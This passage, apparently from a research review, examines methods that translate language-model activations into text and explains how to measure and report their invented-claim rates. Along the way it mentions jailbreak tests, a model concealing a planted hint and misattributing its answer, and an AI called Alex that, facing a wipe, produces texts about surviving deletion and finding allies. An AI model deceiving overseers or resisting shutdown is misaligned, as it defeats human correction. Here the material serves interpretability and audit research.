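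The reported gains over the strongest earlier method are up to 17.1 percentage points for gist and 9.3 for detail. For example, when a small model, Qwen3-4B, read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 62.5% for gist and 62.3% for detail, compared with 45.4% and 53.1% for the strongest earlier method.

These gains do not measure a fall in invention, because the judge scores both wrong answers and refusals as zero, and the second model is instructed to always commit to its best guess. Only the anchor score is lower for an invented name than for an omitted one. In an experiment on Qwen3-4B's own activations, one round of training with the standard reward raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.334, but the anchor score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. The reconstructions conveyed the subject better without getting more names and numbers right.

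Qwen3-32B also answered the questions and judged the answers, both during training and in the main test. The inverter may therefore have learned to write in a way that suits this model. Qwen's judgments correlated at about 0.88 with those of two other models, which supports using it as a judge but doesn't rule out this problem. A better test would use a different model to answer and another to judge. The text also deteriorated, with the share of highly repetitive reconstructions in the Llama example rising from 1.5% to 36.6%.

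More direct evidence on invention comes from 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data. All of the methods read activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier methods | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| AVPO before preference optimization | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
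| AVPO after preference optimization | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| Guessing without any information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names than the earlier methods, but it did so even before preference optimization, so the reward can't be the reason. The two-step design is a more likely explanation. The earlier methods had to answer "What is the patient's name?" directly from the activation, and the question implies that there is a name to give, while AVPO's inverter writes its text without being asked a question. Preference optimization made the results for age and sex worse, and the result for sex fell to chance.

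The table's count of invented names also leaves out other kinds of invention. For example, one summary described a 17-year-old with chest pain who had not had a flu vaccine. The final reconstruction gave no name, but it described a feverish 16-year-old and mentioned a past tuberculosis vaccination.

Even a perfect reconstruction would give an auditor only the prompt, which they usually already have. It could show what information is available at a given layer, but it would not distinguish two models that process the same prompt with different intentions. Giving identical prompts to models with different secret words would test whether AVPO conveys more than the prompt. The training gives no reason to expect this, because it rewards the inverter for reproducing the prompt.

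### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

A different approach restricts what the explainer can learn about the model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, developed at Transluce. An encoder scores 32,768 concepts for each token of a prompt and passes on only the 16 highest. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of the target model, receives these concepts and a question, but not the original activations, and writes an answer. The encoder does not receive the question.

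Each concept has an automatically written label, so a reader can look up what the decoder received. But the limit of 16 applies to each token, so the decoder may receive 800 entries for a prompt of 50 tokens, which is a lot for a person to check.

The encoder and decoder learn together from passages of web text. The target model processes the first 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder reads its activations for the last 16 of them, and the decoder predicts the next 16. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) argues that developers of such methods should choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about the network's internal structure. Predicting web text meets this standard only weakly, because the correct answer is the passage's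 actual continuation, which a language model could often predict from the preceding words alone. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the target's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

The decoder eventually matched LatentQA, a similar method without the concept list, on questions about age and gender, two user attributes left out of this training. The researchers also tested jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. One group of prompts disguised the request as a lesson in a dream. When the researchers asked what the assistant was thinking about, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method scored below 30%. In another group, which used a word game, removing the concept list more than tripled the decoder's success rate, evidently because the list was discarding information that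 the decoder needed.

The 50% figure doesn't measure false alarms, because every prompt in the test was a successful jailbreak. The researchers also tried three wordings of the question and reported the best one for each method and type of jailbreak. A fairer test would include the same dream story with a harmless lesson, such as how to bake bread, and count how often the decoder reports something dangerous. In their test of secret hints, Llama received the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut" and later attributed its answer to its own clever methods. The decoder often revealed the shortcut, but again the researchers didn't report how often it would indicate one when there was none.

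The list also doesn't prevent the decoder from inventing, since the decoder is a full language model and can add to what it receives. Huang and colleagues suggest checking surprising answers against the active concepts. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that referred to legal or formal contexts. The researchers regard this as independent evidence, but the same label covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too.

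Another surprising answer has better support. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Concepts related to dates were active in over 90%. Earlier work at Transluce corrected these errors by suppressing neurons related to dates, which shows that those neurons affected the answer. Researchers could test the claim about liability in a similar way. Removing the legal concept from the list would show whether the decoder's answer depends on it, and suppressing the same direction in Llama would show whether the refusal depends on that direction.

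### Texts that anyone can run through the model

Checking a concept's label still requires a judge. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid this by producing example texts instead of descriptions. They trained a language model, which they call a maximally activating example metamodel (MAEM), to take a direction in the target's activations and write text that produces it. The direction can be an activation, an SAE feature or a steering vector. The score for direction v and text x is

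s(v, x) = the highest cosine between v and the target's activation at any token of x

The reward comes from running the target model on the new text, so there is no reconstructor to share a private code with. Anyone with its weights can repeat the measurement, though for a closed model such as Claude, only the developer could.

The researchers trained one MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B. For activations not used in training, a single text reached an average cosine of 0.76 after they subtracted the average activation, and the best of eight reached 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best match in a collection of 10 million tokens. They also tested the MAEM on 512 SAE features not used in training. In 89% of cases, at least one of eight texts activated the feature. For about 30% of features, the strongest text activated the feature more than anything in the collection did.

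Failures are also visible, which is an advantage over prose explanations. For 6.5% of the features, none of the 64 attempts activated the feature, and an auditor who runs the texts will notice this and can discard those results. But the remaining results will over-represent topics, because the MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables and only 0.1% of those related to topics.

A successful run confirms that a text produces the direction, but the reader still has to work out why. In one example, the target was given a text about a woman who stopped fighting a cart with a bad wheel "by aisle six". The unstated concept was a store, and the MAEM generated a text about someone letting a cart drift through a grocery store. Even if every generated text were similar, the direction might represent stores, shopping carts or the act of giving up. A reader could test these possibilities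 by writing texts about a hospital trolley or a bookshop and running the target on each. The score also depends only on the best-matching token, so much of a text may be irrelevant to the direction.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that a high score can still come with a wrong account of what a direction means. They measured part of this problem by having a language model write feature descriptions from the generated texts. A judge using these descriptions recognized only 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from the collection. The generated texts had too little variety, so the descriptions accurately covered only a narrow part of what the feature responds to. This is a good test of whether a gain extends beyond the cosine, and in this case the gain did not.

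When a judge had to choose what a steering vector represented from ten candidates, it was right 95.8% of the time with the MAEM's texts and 92.8% with NLA explanations. With texts for a different vector, it was never right. But NLAs did better at revealing an unstated intermediate step, such as the animal in a riddle-like question. They named the step in 81.5% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the MAEM. An auditor who accepts only texts that can be checked this way may therefore miss information that an NLA would have provided.

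Claims about intentions also need further evidence. The researchers applied the MAEM to a transcript in which an AI assistant called Alex learns that it will be wiped at 5 pm. The resulting texts mentioned surviving "imminent deletion" and finding potential allies. Running the target model on these texts can confirm that they produce similar activations. But the emails in the transcript describe the planned wipe, so the model might represent that threat without planning to resist it. In a separate test, the MAEM named a topic in 57.1% of cases when the prompt merely mentioned it and in 23.8% when the prompt told the model to focus on it. The researchers suggest that the MAEM may pick up what the prompt makes salient rather than the model's aim. To test this for the Alex transcript, one could change it so that another system will be wiped and check whether the texts still mention survival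 and allies.

### Training the model to be easier to read

All of these methods depend on what the target model happens to store. If an activation contains only the subject of a text, a better explainer can stop inventing details but can't recover the true ones. Dingeto therefore changed the target model. His method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers, called heads, to the model during training. Each head reads the activations at one layer and predicts a fact about the text chosen in advance. The model and the heads train together to minimize

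L = language-modelling loss + w × error of the heads

The first term keeps the model good at predicting text, and the second pushes it to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. The weight w sets the balance between them. A head could adapt to the model in ways that don't carry over to other probes, so Dingeto trained new probes afterwards and reported only their results.

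This precaution mattered when he trained the heads to detect 512 words. Most of these words are absent from any given passage, so the heads reduced their error by always predicting "absent". The training figures looked good, but the fresh probes found no new information. He solved the problem by giving more weight to the rare cases in which a word was present.

In the synthetic stories about characters such as Mia, fresh probes could read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. An NLA trained on the new model also stated them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The explanation of Mia's story now correctly placed her in a forest with a compass, but it still ended with her finding an acorn, while in the story she finds a bead.

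That remaining error is typical. Dingeto checked 2,000 claims for each of two models, of which 800 concerned events that came after the point where he read the activation:

| Claims | False, standard model | False, RECAP model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the activation could contain (1,200) | 733 | 0 |
| Later events it could not contain (800) | 698 | 706 |

Overall, the share of false claims fell from about 72% to 35%. RECAP removed the errors about content that the model could store, but the verbalizer still invented claims about everything else because it had not been trained to leave them out. A developer who reported only the first row could truthfully say that the rate of invented claims was zero.

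The results on Pythia-160M, which learned from real text, are more modest. With 64 chosen words, fresh probes detected whether a word had occurred in the recent text with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for the ordinary model. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, the unit for this loss. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, therefore rose by about 1%, though the true increase could be zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats and perplexity by roughly 15–22%, so making everything readable this way would probably make the model considerably worse at predicting text.

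The verbalizer benefited only partly. The share of its stated words that occurred in the passage rose from 6% to 44%, so most were still false. A probe that checked the verbalizer's claims did much better. At one setting it caught 93% of the false ones, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. When Dingeto replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score, the probe still separated true from false with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing. For content chosen in advance, an auditor should trust the probe over the explanation.

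The protection covers only that content. The RECAP model was no easier to check than the ordinary one on the next 64 words in the frequency ranking, which the heads had never trained on. The protection also fades once the heads are removed. After 250 steps of further training without them, the AUC for one group of chosen words fell from 0.98 to 0.83, and after 2,000 steps it was close to the ordinary model's. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. A developer who uses RECAP therefore has to keep using it throughout later training or retest the final model.

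Applying RECAP to a model's thinking would be much harder, because the heads need correct answers to learn from. Software can check whether a word occurred in the last 64 tokens, but nobody has reliable labels for whether a model suspects it is being tested or intends to deceive. Developers could create labels by planting motives, but they would then have to show that the heads also work on motives that nobody planted. Even if the heads can read a fact, it may play no part in the model's behaviour. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the activation that held the chosen content barely changed what the model did.

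## How to calculate an invented-claim rate that will stand up

Dingeto checked 2,000 claims about the RECAP model and found that 0% or 35% were false, depending on whether the count included claims about later events in the story. Both figures are correct. Every invented-claim rate depends on choices like this one, and researchers have made them so differently that nobody can rank their published figures for NLAs.

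### Published rates side by side

The published shares of true claims range from about 7% to 64%, and the table gives six of them. One comes from *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, the forum study that rewarded correct names, in which software accepted only exact matches.

| Share true | Target model | Claims counted | Judge | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Themes | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
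| 24% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Specific details | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| 25% | Qwen2.5-7B (apparently) | Claims matched for specificity | An independent judge | Dingeto |
| 12% | Qwen3.6-27B | Names and numbers | Matching software | *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* |
| 7.6% | Qwen2.5-7B | All checkable claims, with partial credit | Claude Opus 4.8 | The outside researchers who trained an NLA on false summaries |
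| 7.4% | Qwen2.5-7B | All claims about the text | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Lek and colleagues |

The 64% covers only claims about themes, while the 7.6% covers all kinds of claims and comes from an NLA for a much smaller model. The 7.6% also includes partial credit, so it would be no higher if only fully true claims counted.

The two lowest figures are close, but they come from different NLAs and different rules. Lek and colleagues gave no partial credit and counted a claim against the NLA unless the text stated or implied it. Their judge accepted 7.4% of the released NLA's claims, and 16.3% when they retrained an NLA for the same model with the developers' settings. Dingeto's 25% apparently concerns the same released NLA. If so, the choice of claims, texts and judge more than tripled the share of claims judged true.

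Comparisons within one study are safer. Lek and colleagues ran four released NLAs on the same tasks with the same judge. The judge accepted 7.4% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 16.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 23.7% for Gemma-3-27B and 23.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. The Qwen NLA probably invents more than the Gemma-3-27B NLA, at least on these texts. The figures for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B are too close to rank.

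### Claims, tokens or whole explanations

A judge has to split an explanation into claims before counting them, and how the judge splits it affects the rate. In the Korean-language example from Bazzani and Mossing, the verbalizer described a Cornell announcement as a UC Berkeley student group's presentation at Loyola Chicago. If the judge treats this description as one claim, it is false and the rate is 100%. But a judge could also split it into five claims: the text announces an event, the event promotes Korean, it takes place at an American university, a Berkeley group is presenting, and the university is Loyola. Two of the five are invented, so the rate is 40%. Testers should write their splitting rules before they see any results, and publish the rules with the rate.

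Lek and colleagues also measured the share of an explanation's tokens that belong to unsupported or contradicted claims. For the released Qwen NLA, 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and they contained 74.8% of the tokens. The two measures can rank NLAs differently. The NLA that they trained for Apertus-v1.5-8B, another open model, had a higher percentage of bad claims than the released NLA for Gemma-3-27B (81.3% against 76.3%), but those claims took up less of the text (41.5% against 55.4%).

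An auditor who reads one explanation may care more about whether it contains any invention at all. If each claim has a chance r of being invented, independently of the others, the share of explanations with at least one invention among k claims is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 5% and ten claims per explanation, 40% of explanations contain at least one invented claim, yet a developer could truthfully report that 95% of claims are sound.

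How the rate is averaged can matter as much as the unit. Suppose one explanation makes 2 claims, both true, and another makes 18, of which 9 are invented. Pooling the claims gives 9 ÷ 20 = 45%, but averaging the two explanations' rates gives 25%. The pooled rate is the natural choice for measuring how likely a random claim is to be invented, while averaging is better for comparisons where every explanation should count equally.

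### Uncheckable and vague claims

An invented-claim rate can change enormously depending on how you count claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside interpretability. A language model had written scenes from one person's life, and the study compared 366 days of them with the surviving records. The scenes failed verification on 96.7% of days, but the records contradicted them on only 5.2%. The other failures were unproven, and some of those scenes may have happened without anyone recording them.

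An explanation's invented-claim rate depends on how the tester treats claims that can't be checked. Suppose that out of 100 claims, a judge finds 60 supported, 10 contradicted and 30 uncheckable. The rate is 10% if the uncheckable claims count as true, 40% if they count as invented, and about 14% (10 ÷ 70) if the tester leaves them out. The 14% is a fair estimate for all 100 claims only if the uncheckable ones are as reliable as the others, and nobody knows whether they are. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate the range from 10% to 40%.

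Not every claim in an explanation can be checked against the text. A claim that the text mentions a king called Jungjong is false if he doesn't appear in it. But a claim that the writer is a student may be true even if nothing in the text indicates whether they are. Lek and colleagues label contradicted and unsupported claims separately but combine them in their main rate, so that rate includes some claims that are unproven rather than shown to be false.

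A judge can check an explanation's predictions about what comes next more easily if it can compare them with sampled continuations of the text. In one of their experiments, Bazzani and Mossing gave the judge four continuations of each text, up to 40 tokens long. A verbalizer that mentioned "rabbit" before the word appeared would then get credit if a continuation contained it. But four samples are too few to refute a prediction. If a word appears in 30% of continuations, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of the four will contain it.

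Vague claims lower the invented-claim rate because almost any text supports them. A tester can identify them by checking each claim against, say, ten unrelated texts. A claim that fits most of the ten gives the reader very little information, and the tester should count such claims separately rather than include them in the rate.

### Texts, layers and tokens

A rate applies to the kind of text the tester sampled. Suppose an explainer invents 20% of its claims on web pages and 60% on the logs of an AI agent. On a test set with nine web pages for every log, the overall rate is 24%, but an auditor who reads only logs will find that most claims are invented. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of text avoids this problem.

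In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, explanations mentioned a planted secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when Qwen3-8B made up a fact, explanations were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token in the made-up passage. For six of the secret words, the NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained to read. A tester who tries several positions or layers and reports only the best one will overstate how well the method works in ordinary use.

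The same applies to choosing among explanations. A developer could generate several for the same activation and keep the most accurate. Dingeto generated five per activation and had a judge pick the best one. The false-claim rate fell by only about six points, from 74.7% to 68.8%, but a user without such a judge would not get that improvement.

Developers also choose when to stop training. Lek and colleagues picked the version of each retrained NLA that scored best for usefulness, then reported its invented-claim rate. This is better than picking the version with the fewest inventions, because some of that version's advantage would be luck and disappear on new texts. Training the same NLA again may also change the rate, so a claim about a method, rather than one released model, needs several training runs.

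### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If people cannot check every claim, a language model usually does it, and its mistakes change the rate in a predictable way. Let θ be the true share of invented claims and p the share that the judge flags as invented. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of invented claims that the judge flags. Specificity, q₀, is the share of sound claims that it correctly leaves alone. The flags consist of the inventions that the judge catches plus the sound claims that it wrongly rejects:

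p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving this for θ gives the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of claims and has a sensitivity of 80%. The result then depends almost entirely on its specificity:

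| Specificity | Corrected rate of invented claims |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 0% |

In the last row, the judge would flag 3% of claims even if all of them were sound. A specificity of 96% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. That result would mean the specificity estimate was wrong for these claims or chance had distorted the figures.

The correction can also raise a rate. If a lenient judge catches only half of all inventions and wrongly flags 1 sound claim in 1,000, a true rate of 5.8% would be reported as 3%. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge generally overstates low rates and understates high ones. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity overstates true rates below 13% and understates those above it. With that judge, an NLA that invented 70% of its claims would appear to invent 57%.

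### Checking the judge against people

A judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be measured on claims that people have labelled. Overall agreement with those labels isn't enough. If 3% of claims are invented, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 97% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

Published checks on judges are often small. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a language model read 72 samples of written reasoning and decided whether each invented something the user had done, such as changing their mind. A person labelled 24 of them without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 21, or 87.5%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.59, implying that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. All three disagreements were borderline cases that did not change the study's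 reported rate. But with only 24 samples, the true level of agreement could be from about 68% to 97%.

A second language model can't replace people in checking labels. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* used additional models to repeat some of its labels and warns that their agreement shows consistency, not correctness, because the models may share the same errors. *ReFACT* (2026), a benchmark of scientific answers with marked errors, found that when models chose the wrong passage, 61% of their choices were unrelated in meaning to the real error. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an F1 score of 0.67 when it judged answers one at a time and 0.53 when it compared two side by side. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Newer judges may do better, but people should check which claim a judge rejected and why, as well as its verdict on the whole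 explanation.

Even a well-tested judge may perform differently on another explainer's output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound and invented claims equally often. Fiedler had language models mark answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On maths, another judge had nearly the same J for both models, 0.64 and 0.67. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

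Correcting one model's score with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on another model can reverse a comparison, as happened in one of Fiedler's tests. Suppose explainer A invents 20% of its claims and explainer B 25%, but B's inventions are harder to spot. The judge catches 80% of A's and 50% of B's, and wrongly flags 2% of sound claims from either. It therefore flags 17.6% of A's claims and 14% of B's. Correcting both with the figures measured on A gives 20% for A and about 15% for B, so B wrongly appears to be the better explainer.

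A low reported rate is credible only if people have tested the judge on the same kind of claim, from the same explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their evaluation-awareness grader with human judgments, but that provides little evidence about the accuracy of the separate judge that counted false claims. Testing a judge on claims about the input text also doesn't show that it can assess claims about what a model is thinking.

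The number of labels matters as well. If people confirm that 300 claims are sound and the judge wrongly flags 3 of them, its estimated specificity is 99%, but the true value could be as low as 97%. Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with that of the test itself:

variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of claims the judge assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and invented claims that people labelled. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 1,000 claims, and its specificity is 99% on 300 labelled sound claims and its sensitivity 80% on 100 labelled invented ones. The corrected rate is then 2.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 4.5%. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that improve the interval for small samples. Even if the judge assessed a million claims, the interval would still run from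 about 1.1% to 3.9%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 300 labelled sound claims. When invented claims are rare, labelling more sound claims narrows the interval much more than labelling more invented ones.

### How many claims to check

Finding no invented claims does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding none in n independent claims is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

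r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 claims, this 95% upper bound is about 1% if the judge catches every invention and about 1.25% if it catches 80% of them.

Claims from the same explanation are not independent, because they all describe one activation and a verbalizer that has misread the subject may get several of them wrong. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which a sample has to grow to make up for such clustering. With m claims per explanation and a correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

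design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten claims and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The tester then needs about 300 × 2.8 = 840 claims, from 84 explanations, to reach the same 1% bound. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs 1,650 claims. Since extra claims from the same explanation add relatively little information, sampling many texts and taking one explanation from each is better, as Bazzani and Mossing did with their 1,000 documents.

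When a test does find inventions, Wilson's formula gives a suitable interval for the rate:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Eidt and Feldhus reported that ELIA's checker verified 120 of 125 claims about circuit features. The observed error rate is therefore 5 ÷ 125 = 4%, and the interval runs from about 2% to 9%. If those claims were clustered with a design effect of 2.8, they would give about as much information as 45 independent claims, and the interval would widen to about 1–14%. The checker verified all 36 claims for another type of explanation, but the true error rate there could still be about 8%.

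The bootstrap is a simple way to allow for clustering without estimating a correlation. The tester draws whole documents at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual claims instead would ignore the clustering. Dingeto's bootstrap interval for grounded claims, 3.2–5.2% around an estimate of 4.2%, is almost exactly what 1,517 independent claims would give. Either the claims in his audit were hardly clustered, or the interval is too narrow. A design effect of 2.8 would widen it to about 2.5–5.9%, which wouldn't change his conclusion that few claims were grounded.

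An interval of this kind does not account for a mistake about what the test measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which more data reduces, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim researchers make about it. For example, checking more claims about input texts would not show how often claims about a model's intentions are invented.

### Lowering the rate by saying less

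The easiest way to lower an invented-claim rate is to leave out the claims most likely to be wrong. In an explanation with one theme, two names and five details, the Opus 4.6 NLA would get about 2.4 of the eight claims right on average. If it gave only the theme, its invented-claim rate would fall from 70% to 36%, but each explanation would contain only 0.64 true claims on average.

Adding safe claims also lowers the rate. An explainer with 200 inventions among 800 claims has a rate of 25%. If it adds 3,200 statements such as "the text is in English", the rate falls to 5%, even though all 200 inventions remain.

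Bazzani and Mossing saw this happen when they penalized false claims throughout an NLA's training. False claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations grew vaguer and more hedged. For the Cornell announcement, the new verbalizer no longer named Berkeley or Loyola and instead described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" in a "likely university setting". This description is more accurate and keeps a reader from blaming the wrong university, but it gives an auditor much less to investigate.

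The researchers then tried rewarding accuracy only in a final 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of ordinary training. The share of true claims rose substantially, while a vagueness score from Claude Opus 4.8 increased only from 3.2 to 3.6. Most other measures held up, but the NLA became less likely to name concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Opus 4.8 both gave the rewards and judged the final claims, so some of the gain may reflect what it tends to accept. Using a different judge, with its verdicts checked against human ones, could settle this.

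A developer has to report coverage and specificity alongside the invented-claim rate to make these tactics detectable. Coverage is the share of facts on a predetermined list that the explanations state correctly. The facts may come from the text or from something researchers planted in the model. In the hypothetical test below, three explainers describe the same 100 activations, and each activation has five listed facts.

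| Explainer | Claims | Invented | Invented-claim rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 800 | 200 | 25% | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Brief | 200 | 10 | 5% | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Vague | 800 | 40 | 5% | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The rate alone would make the brief and vague explainers look equally good and the detailed one look worst. Which is best depends on the use. An auditor who can check every claim against other evidence might accept 200 invented claims to learn 350 facts, whereas someone who must act on an explanation immediately might prefer the brief one.

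Specificity (of a claim, as opposed to a judge) is how much the claim rules out. Lek and colleagues measure it for whole explanations with pairs of similar texts that give opposite answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. A judge answers the question about one text, first from that text's explanation and then from the other text's. The score is

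log [probability of the correct answer with the right explanation ÷ probability with the other explanation]

An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero, even though it is true. In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, the score roughly doubled during training, from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. Most of the rise came from the other text's explanation misleading the judge more, rather than from the right explanation helping it more. Late in training, the right explanation raised the probability of the correct answer from 50% to about 68–82% on average. A developer should report this gain separately, because an explainer can increase the combined score just by making its explanations more misleading about similar texts.

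Lek and colleagues also developed a method called Flow-NLA and reported how useful its explanations were alongside its rate of invented claims. It rewards an explanation for narrowing the range of activations that could fit, rather than for producing one close guess. On Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 77.8% for their NLA with the standard reward. A judge could classify the input text almost as well from Flow-NLA's explanations (83.8% against 84.2%) and was equally good at picking the true continuation. So Flow-NLA probably didn't lower its rate just by saying less. But most of the classification tasks concern general properties such as topic, sentiment and tense, so an explainer could do well on them while leaving out many of the names and details that an auditor needs.

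## What an independent audit would need

How much an outsider can confirm about an explanation method depends on which parts of it they can run. Lek and colleagues could count the false claims in the explanations from four NLAs because Anthropic had released those NLAs. For the Claude NLAs, they could only cite Anthropic's published scores.

| Kind of check | Access required | Claims it could confirm |
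|---|---|---|
| Replication on an open model | Public weights of the target, verbalizer and reconstructor, which also give the activations | How often the method invents claims on that model, and whether its claims matter to the reconstruction |
| Outside test of a closed model with the developer's tools | Explanations of texts that the tester chose, and preferably the activations | How often claims about the input text are true, and how many would be true of another text |
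| Full audit with the auditor's own tools | Activations, the training data, and the ability to run and alter the target, verbalizer and reconstructor | Whether an activation contains what a claim names, whether that affects the output, and where a behaviour came from |

### What each part of the system adds

A tester who has only the explanations can judge their claims about the texts submitted, compare them with texts they don't belong to, and give the same task to an explainer that sees only the text. The tester can also run Denamganaï's version of the reconstructor swap, which needs no activations from the target model. Even after these tests, a correct name in an explanation may be a lucky guess.

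With the activations, the tester can train probes and a new reconstructor to find out whether the name could be read from them. The tester must run the developer's own reconstructor to see whether it relies on particular claims when they are flipped. To test whether a concept affects an answer, the tester has to alter the target's activations while the target writes. Training data matters when a claim is about the origin of a behaviour. Anthropic confirmed its suspicion about the replies in Russian by finding the faulty training examples, which an outsider without the data could not have done.

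Weights are harder to share than they appear in the table. A verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so if Anthropic gave auditors a Claude verbalizer, it would in effect be giving them a version of Claude. Auditors of closed models will therefore probably have to work on the developer's computers. An interface that takes texts, edited explanations and altered activations as input would let them run most of the tests without being able to copy the weights.

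### What outsiders can test now

Dingeto's claim flips, Denamganaï's swap and Sood's tests of influence were possible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and open-model NLAs. Neuronpedia also hosts a page where anyone can generate explanations from these NLAs without a powerful computer.

An outsider who trains an NLA might also measure more invention than the original recipe produces because they chose a bad value for the constant by which the software multiplies each activation. The developers found that the verbalizer is "meaningfully sensitive" to this constant, and they call their method of choosing it imperfect. It is safer to start with a released NLA and check that its FVE matches the published figure.

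Even an exact replication provides little evidence about the rate for Claude. The share of accepted claims varied about threefold among the released NLAs that Lek and colleagues compared, although the developers had trained them all with the same method.

Outside evaluators have examined Claude models, but for other purposes. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from the developer. It ran the tasks through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to a model and receive the reply. An auditor could not check an NLA through an API that returns only replies.

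METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the model for which Anthropic counted false claims. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the risk report, and METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. But METR reviewed the February version, three months before Anthropic published the count, and the published rates for Opus 4.6 rest on Anthropic's own measurements.

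### A protocol for an audit

An auditor with access to a closed model could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claims to be tested and the rule for passing each one, and publish both before the test.
2. Collect new test texts and keep them secret until the test.
3. Choose a judge that the developer did not train, have people check its verdicts, and train a new reconstructor.
4. Record which versions of the target and the verbalizer are under test and which layer the NLA reads. Generate one explanation for each activation.
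5. Run the controls, including an explainer that sees only the text.
6. Publish every result that the plan promised, including failures.
7. Repeat the test when the target or the explainer changes.

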